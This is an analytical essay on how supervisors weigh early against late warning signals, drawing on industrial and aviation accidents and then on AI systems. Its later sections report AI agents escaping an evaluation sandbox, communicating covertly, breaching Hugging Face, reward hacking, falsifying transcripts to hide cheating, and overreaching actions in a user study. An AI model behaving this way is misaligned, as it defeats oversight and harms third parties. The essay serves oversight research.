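For eight hours, the controller compensates for the sludge by opening the valve further, so the level barely moves. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate. The level rises by about 12 centimetres in the next hour and 38 in the hour after that, because the sludge keeps building up. The high-level alarm at 2.4 metres sounds only 24 minutes before the tank overflows, and the operator needs ten of those minutes to shut off the inflow.

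The flow meters gave the earliest warning when the valve jammed, but here inflow and outflow stay equal for eight hours, so there is no mismatch to detect. The level gauge reads 2 metres with or without the sludge, so that reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. Of these readings, only the valve opening changes, and it shows how much the controller is compensating. An operator who noticed it at 75% would have about six hours to act.

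David Woods, who studies how people and automation fail together, calls this pattern decompensation. Doctors use the same word when a failing heart can no longer meet the body's demands. During the long, quiet phase, an operator has little reason to look at the valve opening, even if it is on the screen, and then has little time to find out what is wrong once the collapse begins.

### China Airlines 006: the turning control wheel

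On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report*, in 1986.

The remaining engines pushed harder on the left than on the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder on the tail, but the autopilot couldn't use the rudder. It instead turned the control wheel to the left, which moved panels on the wings. The flight recorder data show that this worked for a limited time.

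| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

The engine stopped completely at about 10:12:42, and the autopilot reached its limit a minute later. The aircraft then began to roll right, taking 35 seconds to go from level to 23 degrees but only 17 seconds to roll another 41 degrees.

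The NTSB found that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel gave an early sign that the aircraft was becoming harder to control. By 10:14:00 the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees, and until then the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, gave the captain no cause for concern. The wheel was in plain sight, but the captain didn't regularly scan it and his hands weren't on it.

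The captain gave nearly all his attention to the falling airspeed. The loss of speed was dangerous, and it also made the roll harder to resist, because the panels on the wings lose force as air flows over them more slowly. But he responded by trying to lower the nose, which did nothing about the uneven thrust. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within a few seconds the wheel returned to the centre, removing the correction that had been slowing the roll.

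The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed. They regained control only after coming out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". This explains the period up to 10:13:58 better than what followed. For the last 52 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, the attitude indicator showed the bank, and it was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

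His training manual did include a way to undo the masking. After an engine failure on autopilot, the pilot was to add thrust and adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly central, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The wheel's position shows how much the autopilot is correcting, so a pilot who centers it this way removes the need for that correction before taking over.

The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the preceding days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. Losing the engine was therefore not enough to cause the accident. Accident reports usually leave out uneventful cases like these. The NTSB mentions them but doesn't describe what those crews saw or did with the autopilot, so we can't tell whether anyone noticed the control wheel.

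### Turkish Airlines 1951: two automatic systems at odds

The 747's autopilot was compensating for a broken engine. On 25 February 2009, one automatic system on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 compensated for another's error.

As the aircraft approached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The autothrottle therefore cut engine power as though the aircraft were about to touch down. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that the aircraft was at 1,950 feet when the fault appeared. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, the autopilot meanwhile kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct path to the runway.

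The path therefore stayed normal while the aircraft lost speed. Lift depends on the square of airspeed, so the autopilot had to increase the wing's angle to the oncoming air by larger and larger amounts. After a 10% loss of speed, the wing needs an angle that would have given 23% more lift at the original speed. The figure is 56% after a 20% loss and 104% after a 30% loss. Beyond a certain angle, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and lift falls, which is called a stall. At that point the autopilot could no longer compensate, like a controller whose valve is already fully open.

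The earliest signs were the impossible altitude reading and the engines at idle. The falling speed and rising nose came next. The last sign was the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew did not heed the loss of speed until the shaker went off. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people and injuring 120.

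The idle engines may have counted for so little partly because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. A crew in that position has to descend and slow down at the same time, so it would expect low power. For a while, idle engines were about as likely with a working autothrottle as with a faulty one. They became strong evidence of a fault only once the aircraft was on the correct path at the correct speed and the power stayed low.

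This doesn't excuse the crew's response to the later signs. The investigators mainly criticized the crew for neglecting or dismissing indications that they should abandon the landing and try again. Pilots can act on those indications without understanding the autothrottle, for example by abandoning any approach that isn't stable by a set height.

The altimeter had also malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb. People who could review several flights together were best placed to act on that history, as with the high levels in earlier startups at Texas City.

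### Air Transat 236: a leak that looked like an imbalance

On 24 August 2001, a fuel pipe cracked on the right engine of an Air Transat Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon. *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by Portugal's accident investigators, GPIAA, puts the start of the leak at 04:38.

Just before 05:00, the crew noticed their first odd readings, which were of the right engine's oil. Its quantity was lower than the left engine's, its temperature was 65 °C compared with 110 °C, and its pressure was nearly twice as high. Fuel cools the oil on this engine, and because the leak was downstream of the oil cooler, extra fuel was rushing through the cooler. Cold oil is thicker, which raised its pressure and slowed its return to the reservoir where the sensor measures the quantity.

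A fuel leak therefore explained all three readings, but only someone who knew to consider one would have seen the connection. Every reading was within limits, so no warning appeared. The crew searched the manuals, found no similar case, and concluded that the indications were probably wrong. They also radioed the company's maintenance centre, which promised to look into it.

The standard fuel check had just given a normal result. At 04:57, as the aircraft passed a waypoint, the crew compared the fuel on board with the plan and found 6.8 tonnes more than the minimum, close to the 6.9 to 7.2 tonnes found at earlier checks. The leak had started slowly, and only about half a tonne had leaked by then.

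Meanwhile, a computer was moving fuel forward from a tank in the tail. It normally does this to keep the aircraft balanced and the wing tanks supplied. On this flight it also replaced fuel that was leaking from the right wing. The table shows the effect in tonnes. The leak figures are estimates based on GPIAA's record of the total fuel. They assume that each engine burned its normal 2.6 tonnes an hour and that all the fuel from the tail went to the right wing.

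| Time | Leaked so far | Moved from the tail | Difference between the wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:58 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 05:11 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 05:30 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 05:33 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Between 05:11 and 05:30, nearly 4 tonnes of fuel leaked out, but the difference between the wings grew by less than 1 tonne. The aircraft's monitoring system displays an advisory when the difference reaches 3 tonnes, and it did so at 05:33, three minutes after the tail tank ran dry. GPIAA estimates that the transfer delayed the advisory by about 25 minutes. The estimates in the table suggest a delay of 17 or 18 minutes, since without the transfer the difference would have reached 3 tonnes at about 05:15.

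The computer displayed the fuel transfer throughout. One message indicated that fuel was moving forward, and another that the transfer was complete, both in green, the colour that means all is well. The crew didn't recall seeing either. Both messages appear on every normal flight, and only their timing was unusual. Without a leak, the transfer would have ended at about 05:50, 20 minutes later than it did.

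### How the crew weighed the evidence

The advisory described the problem as a fuel imbalance, which the crew regarded as routine. The captain carried out the procedure from memory, opening a valve between the two sides and switching off the right-hand pumps so that both engines drew fuel from the left. He did not take account of a note in the written procedure that crews who suspected a leak should use a different procedure. With the valve open, the left wing also fed the leak, and its rate of fuel loss rose from 2.6 tonnes an hour to about 19.

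Soon afterwards the crew saw that they had 8.5 tonnes less fuel than they should have. At 05:45 they turned towards Lajes airport in the Azores, but both pilots believed a computer fault was producing the low readings. According to GPIAA, they still believed this after the right engine ran out of fuel at 06:13.

The pilots doubted there was a leak because they had received no other warnings, the engine readings were normal, and cabin crew who looked out at the wings saw no leaking fuel. None of this was strong evidence. The monitoring system had no fuel leak warning, so it would not have alerted them even if there was a leak, and the cabin crew were looking out into the dark. Neither pilot had ever experienced a fuel leak, in training or in flight, and the airline gave no training on them. The pilots did have good reason to think leaks were rare.

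Even so, the crew didn't need to believe in the leak to act as though there was one. A small probability of a leak was enough to justify closing the valve, because missing a leak was so much worse than taking a needless precaution. Closing it would have saved the left side's fuel if the readings were true and done little harm if they were false, since each engine could have run on its own side's fuel. GPIAA calculates that if the crew had stopped balancing the fuel at 05:45 and kept the valve closed, they would have landed at Lajes with 3.9 tonnes to spare.

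The captain considered the fuel-leak procedure later in the flight. He rejected the version for a leak away from the engine because he thought it required descending to 20,000 feet, where the aircraft would have less range when fuel was critical.

A predictive display added to the confusion. The flight computer estimated how much fuel would be left on arrival, but it counted only what the engines were burning, so each estimate was too high and each was lower than the last. At 06:05 the crew still expected to arrive with 1 tonne. Three minutes later they realised they wouldn't reach the island under power. The steady fall in the estimates was better evidence of a problem than any single estimate, because an accurate forecast would have stayed about the same.

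The left engine stopped at 06:26, 65 nautical miles from Lajes. The pilots glided there and landed, and all 306 people on board survived.

The masking delayed the advisory and made a fuel loss look like an imbalance, but it left some lead time. There was still enough fuel when the advisory appeared, and the total fuel on board had been falling too fast since 04:38, which transfers between tanks could not hide. The display showed this total as a number, so the pilots had to work out how fast it was falling themselves.

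In 1997, the crew of an Air France A320 had a similar leak. They also balanced the fuel and wondered whether the readings were false, and a colleague who checked the wings at night saw nothing. But they closed the connecting valve once the two sides were level. A later procedure required them to reopen it, so they did, then decided the procedure didn't suit the situation and closed the valve after about 90 seconds. One engine stopped, but the other still had fuel and they landed normally. The flight was much shorter, so the comparison is loose, but it shows a crew can protect the remaining fuel without being sure of the cause.

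### Knight Capital: 97 emails and a position screen

The early signs of Knight Capital's failure in 2012 appeared where nobody treated them as a warning, although no controller was hiding the problem by holding a reading steady. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was a large American stock trading firm. Before trading on 1 August, its staff had installed new software on the computers that sent customers' orders to the market, but they missed one of the eight. That computer still held a disused program, which some of the new orders set running when the market opened at 9:30. The program could no longer tell when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. Players in Sterman's beer game make a similar mistake when they ignore beer already on order, but the program also ignored orders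 that had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion in unintended sales, and it lost more than $460 million.

The early sign had arrived about an hour and a half before the market opened, leaving ample time to act if someone read it. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named the order-routing system and an error involving the old program. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

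The late sign was a screen that showed the firm's positions. It sounded no alarm and didn't show the trading limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, much like the alarm printer at Three Mile Island. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed in about a second if they had built up evenly. No one watching a screen could have reacted in time to prevent that, though a prompt alarm could still have shortened the 45 minutes.

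Like the Air Transat crew, Knight's staff tried to fix a problem before they had identified it. Their first attempts made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven computers where it was working, and the old program then ran on those as well.

### Does it help to show the automation's effort?

If the controller's effort is the early sign, an obvious remedy is to display it. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this to work. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, considered someone watching an operator steer a cursor after a moving target. The joystick sets the cursor's speed, so its movement comes before the cursor's, just as a flow changes before a level. If the operator moves the joystick in proportion to the remaining gap, an observer can estimate where the target is:

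estimated target = cursor position + joystick command ÷ operator's gain

The gain is how strongly the operator responds to a given gap. In a simulation that included the operator's reaction time, the typical error of this estimate was about 30% smaller than that of an estimate from the cursor alone.

They then tested the idea on ten people aged 20 to 26. Each participant watched three moving targets and a cursor for 90 seconds at a time, and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. A human operator, who stood in for the automation, switched between targets. In one condition the participant saw only the screen. In another, a joystick in front of the participant copied the operator's movements. In the third, the participant also rested a hand on that joystick and felt it move.

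| | Screen only | Joystick in view | Hand on the joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the right target | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in noticing a switch | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |

The only significant difference between two conditions was that accuracy was higher when participants felt the joystick than when they saw it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that feeling the command is better than not having it at all. The operator also tracked the targets less accurately in both joystick conditions, which probably made the participants' task harder. This could have hidden some of the benefit of touch, and it may partly explain the poor result when the joystick was in view.

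Participants said they either ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting. The captain of China Airlines 006 similarly had a wheel turning in front of him that he wasn't holding. The NTSB thought he would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand. The experiment fits that view only loosely, because Gilbert and colleagues asked people to identify a target rather than catch a fault, and nobody had to watch for hours while nothing happened.

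The NTSB cites 1978 work by Kessel and Wickens in which people had to detect changes in how a simulated system responded. People who steered the system noticed the changes sooner than people who watched an autopilot steer it. Steering gives a person the feel of the controls, but it also keeps them busy with the task, so the result doesn't show how much a display of the autopilot's effort would help on its own.

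### What the extra display costs

A display of how hard the automation is working takes attention from something else. The 747's captain was already not looking at an instrument next to the one he was watching, so he would probably have missed another dial too. Feedback through touch may take less attention because it leaves the eyes free, but a refinery has too many valves for an operator to keep a hand on each one.

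Effort also changes for harmless reasons. If the tank's inflow rises from 60 to 80 cubic metres an hour, a clean valve opens to 80%, and an alarm set at 80% would sound although nothing is wrong. With the inflow at 60, the same alarm would take five hours to detect the sludge. Dividing the flow through the valve by its opening avoids the problem. The result is 100 for a clean valve at any flow and falls steadily as sludge builds up. An alarm set to sound when the result falls to 85 would do so after three hours, about seven hours before the spill, and a change in the inflow wouldn't set it off.

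The A330's pilots needed to do the same kind of calculation. Fuel used plus fuel still on board should equal fuel at departure, but by 05:11 the total was about 2 tonnes short. The airline's procedures told pilots to compare these figures at each waypoint, but waypoints could be most of an hour apart. According to FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew*, the investigators called for an automatic warning as soon as such a discrepancy begins to develop.

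Automation could also require the crew's approval before it compensates. GPIAA calls this management by consent and contrasts it with management by exception, in which the automation acts alone and involves the crew only when it can't handle the problem. A request to empty the tail tank about 20 minutes early might have made the Air Transat pilots wonder why. But the computer makes a series of small transfers on every flight, and pilots who approve each one would soon have as little reason to think about the next request as the Air Transat pilots had for reading the green message. Requiring approval only for unusually early or large transfers would make more sense.

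How forcefully a display should interrupt depends on how long the automation can keep compensating for the fault. Operators have hours to deal with the sludge, so a line on a maintenance list may be enough. The 747's autopilot reached its limit a minute after the engine stopped, so a warning about the wheel would have had to draw the captain's attention away from the airspeed within that minute.

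## What are the early and late signals for AI systems, and how have people handled them?

People who supervise AI systems also have to weigh early signals against late ones. The signals depend on the kind of system. A predictive model produces a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, often with nobody watching each step.

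### A lending model that has to wait a year

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and uses a model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. 80% of borrowers are employees, who default 4% of the time, and 20% are self-employed, who default 10% of the time. The model's estimates are right for both groups, so it predicts that 5.2% of all loans will default.

The lender can compare each month's borrowers with those in the data that engineers used to build the model. This comparison doesn't require loan outcomes, so a shift in the input data shows up almost at once. Measured accuracy is the lagging display, because nobody can count January's defaults until the following January.

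But a shift in the data doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate, and the model can become less accurate without any shift. The table shows one example of each.

| | Employees / self-employed | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults | Shift in the input data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% / 20% | 5.2% | 5.2% | None |
| More self-employed people borrow | 50% / 50% | 7.0% | 7.0% | Large |
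| Layoffs double the employees' default rate | 80% / 20% | 5.2% | 8.4% | None |

The reason is that the chance of meeting a particular kind of borrower with a particular outcome has two parts:

P(borrower type and outcome) = P(borrower type) × P(outcome, given the borrower type)

A data monitor checks only whether the mix of borrowers has changed. The model estimates a given borrower's chance of default, so its estimates stay right as long as that chance stays the same.

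Lenders often summarise a shift with the population stability index. For each group, they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and add up the results. When the mix goes from 80/20 to 50/50, the index is 0.42, well above 0.25, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for a major shift. After the layoffs, the index is zero, although the model now underestimates defaults by more than a third.

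Overall accuracy can also fall without the model getting any worse. Suppose the lender scores the model on a yes-or-no forecast, and the model forecasts that everybody will repay. It is right 94.8% of the time with the original mix and 93% with the 50/50 mix, because more of the new borrowers default. A shift towards employees would raise its score without any improvement in the model.

Some shifts make a model worse, especially when the new borrowers are unlike anyone in the original data. A data-shift warning is therefore worth investigating, but the presence or absence of one is only weak evidence of whether the model still works.

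### What the lender can learn before the year is up

If the lender waits a full year after the layoffs begin, it will make 12,000 loans using the wrong estimates and have about 380 more defaults than it expected. It can get an earlier sign by counting borrowers who stop paying soon after borrowing. Suppose a quarter of the people who will default stop paying within three months, and nobody else does. Out of January's 1,000 loans, the lender expects 13 such cases but sees about 21. A count that high would occur by chance about one month in 40, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. By the end of June, the lender can add the February and March loans, for a total of about 63 cases where it expected 39, which is very unlikely to be chance.

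The outcomes can also stay hidden permanently. If the lender responds to a data shift by rejecting self-employed people, it will never find out whether they would have repaid. Similarly, the operator who switches off the heater after an early alarm will never find out what would have happened if it had stayed on.

### Signals from agents

An agent produces many more early signals than a lending model does. Many agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Monitoring software can search this reasoning and the actions that follow for signs of trouble. Late signals include outages, complaints and totals.

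| Signal | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on the agent's reasoning | Often before the action | The text may not reflect what caused the action |
| Flag on an action | During the attempt or soon after | Harmless actions can look the same |
| Outage or complaint | After some damage | Without one, the damage may just be unnoticed |
| Incident count or weekly success rate | At the end of the reporting period | It can look normal, or even improve, while the agent misbehaves |

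The success rate can be particularly misleading. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a week and solves 700. If it starts copying the answers to another 50, its success rate rises from 70% to 75%. A manager who watches only the weekly rate will think the agent has improved, much as the operators at Texas City saw a reassuring level reading while the tower filled.

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Because the agent was in training, the score made it more likely to do something similar again. Researchers call this reward hacking.

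An AI agent can also alter the record that people use to check it, a source of error that a tank's level gauge doesn't have. In July 2026, agents with impossible tasks tried to hide from an automatic scorer that they had cheated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

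### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the warnings

Those agents belonged to OpenAI and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. They could all fetch software from a shared internal package service.

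The technical report, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, gives these dates for the warnings and the responses.

| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging notes through the package service, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | "An internal team" | No action on record |
| 27 June | An alert that something was scanning the internal network | On-call responders | Investigated, and advised that stopping the run was not required |
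| 4–5 July | The package service failed late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July | Incident responders | Took the service offline on 5 July, then rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning on record | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Disclosed it publicly on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's incident responders | Began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |
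| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The unexpected activity began before anyone noticed it. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board.

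On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness involved. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker the next day. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents in the new evaluations had reached the internet again, and later that day they had another message board.

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were the likely attackers.

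### Did OpenAI miss the signals?

A team spotted the activity in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, but the follow-up failed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, instead write that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot it, going back to late May.

OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board when they dealt with the outage in early July. By then, the team that saw it in May had known for more than five weeks. The responders on 27 June seem to have known too, since the report says they linked the alert to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board. That description may rely partly on what OpenAI learned later. If it doesn't, two groups of employees had information that the people rebuilding the service needed.

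As a result, the leaders treated the outage mainly as a security problem in the package service. Their repairs addressed that problem but not the reason the agents were looking for ways out. The Air Transat crew made a similar mistake when they treated a fuel leak as a fuel imbalance.

### Why did the run continue after 27 June?

The response on 27 June is the closest this case comes to showing how people weigh an early signal. The responders let the run continue, and OpenAI took the service offline only after it had failed, which fits the pattern of waiting for the late signal before acting. But the report omits most of what we would need to judge the decision.

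The number of similar flags that had been harmless isn't reported. Agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so network scanning may be common during these tests. But the responders investigated the alert rather than dismissing it as false, traced it to a real cause, and judged that the cause didn't require stopping the run. This makes the alert more like a nuisance alarm than a cry-wolf case.

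Even a good record might not have justified the decision. Suppose that missing an intrusion into another company does 500 times as much harm as stopping a test run needlessly. Stopping is worthwhile if more than about 1 such discovery in 500 would lead to an intrusion. The responders would have needed about 1,500 earlier cases without an intrusion to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that.

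But the responders may not have thought another company was at risk. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and responders who trusted it would have expected any damage to stay inside. They also had no past incident to learn from. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that a safety employee later messaged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying they had never seen anything like the incident and thought nobody else had either.

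OpenAI says only that the warnings went to an internal team and on-call staff. It doesn't say whom the on-call staff advised or who could have stopped the run. It now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause or end the affected work. This suggests that authority had been unclear, though a company could also promise clearer rules after an accident that unclear authority didn't cause.

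Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. METR, an outside investigator, says that its work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or the earlier incidents in training, and virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

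Some evidence suggests that managers wanted to avoid delays. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested a dangerous product without proper supervision, and Altman disputes that description. This evidence doesn't show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

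### Would acting sooner have prevented the intrusion?

OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". But an earlier response might not have prevented the intrusion.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it came from evaluations that OpenAI started on or after 7 July, with a rebuilt package service and a new message board. Responders would also have had to change or postpone those later evaluations.

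Acting in late May could have made more difference, because OpenAI was still training the model that later drove most of the attack. During its training, agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. The company's later review of one training run behind this model found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Waiting to deal with a tank's stuck valve loses time, but waiting for a late signal from an agent still in training may also give the training process more time to reinforce the fault.

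Another early sign was available before the tests started. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. In July, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Nobody seems to have treated the unsolved tasks as a warning, just as nobody at Knight Capital treated the 97 emails as one, although such signs are much easier to recognize in hindsight.

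### A display that nobody had connected

The agents' reasoning contained far clearer warnings than a network scan. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." An honest agent working on its assigned task would hardly ever write this, so the statement has a very high likelihood ratio. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not connected them to these evaluations. In this respect, the case, like Chernobyl, is evidence about a missing display.

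Nobody could have kept up with the message board by hand either. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute, so a reader who spent ten seconds on each would have fallen further and further behind. METR, which investigated afterwards, still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and tested it on recordings of the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in that test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a new incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began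 reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

The September result is better evidence than the replay. When OpenAI reviewed old recordings after the incident, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to catch this type of behaviour. A monitor improved this way will naturally do well on the same incident. The published results also don't include a false-alarm rate. If the system flags 50 harmless cases for every real one, people could start to discount its alerts, as participants did in the cry-wolf experiments. A fast alert also doesn't guarantee a fast response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool did raise an alert, and people investigated it.

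The response on 19 July was much firmer. Responders began stopping the runs on the same day as the alert, although no service had failed. This suggests that OpenAI's staff did not act only on late signals. But between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Software agents leave operators very little time to act on a warning compared with a slow chemical process.

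### How often do people approve what an agent shouldn't do?

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how well 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI agent. Each person supervised the agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases, during which it proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

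A request for approval is an early signal, because it comes before the action and describes what the agent is about to do. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an AI model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

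| | Approve every action | AI model screens actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of the seven overreaching actions that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of requests for overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups. They blocked less than the group asked to approve each action, and that difference was statistically significant. Their difference from the group with the AI model was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

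People also seem to have made little use of the information in the screening model's requests. The model asked about all seven overreaching actions but only three of the 11 required ones, so 70% of its requests concerned something the agent shouldn't do, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. People who received the model's requests therefore had more reason to be suspicious of them, but they approved slightly more of the overreaching actions. They may not have known how good the screening was, so the result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the dot experiments, where researchers told participants how accurate their aid was.

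The approval rates probably overstate how many mistakes people made. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of people in every group approved. Many people would be glad of such a call even if they hadn't asked for it. Without the airport call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%. No real money or data was at stake. The study is a preprint by a single author, and after the random assignment had ended, Yan added some people to the group that set rules.

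### Checking without finding the fault

Supervisors of AI agents can also check the work afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they produced useful evidence but misread it. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others.

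A test that would pass with or without the defect has a likelihood ratio of 1, so running it ten times gives a supervisor no more reason for confidence than not running it. As in the life-support experiments, a record of how much someone checked would be a poor guide to how well they checked.

There is still little research on how people supervise agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, points out that most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Neither Yan's experiment nor *Looks Fine to Me* shows people an early flag that conflicts with a late result. How people weigh such conflicts, which were central to the control-room accidents, therefore appears to be untested for AI agents, and the findings about cue weight have to come from other kinds of work.

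### Do agents make their supervisors worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments. Two of the three work at Hugging Face.

Their argument starts with the load on the user, who has to get a task done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People get tired of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

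On longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation," in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Someone who rarely does the work loses the skill to judge it, and a beginner may never develop that skill. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, so if inattentive users approve bad actions, later systems could learn that those actions are acceptable.

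The short-term part of the argument has better support than the long-term part. Yan's participants approved many actions that nobody had requested, which fits the claim that asking for permission is a weak safeguard. Their sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to lose a skill, so poor supervision can occur without skill loss. Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, rather than from supervising agents.

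The argument also explains only part of what happened at OpenAI. The responders on 27 June were specialists who investigated the alert and traced its source. Their decision, and the failure to tell the right people about the message board, look more like problems of judgement and organisation than of tired users clicking "approve". To test whether agents make people worse at supervising them, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, plant errors in the agents' work, and compare how many errors those people catch at the beginning and at the end.

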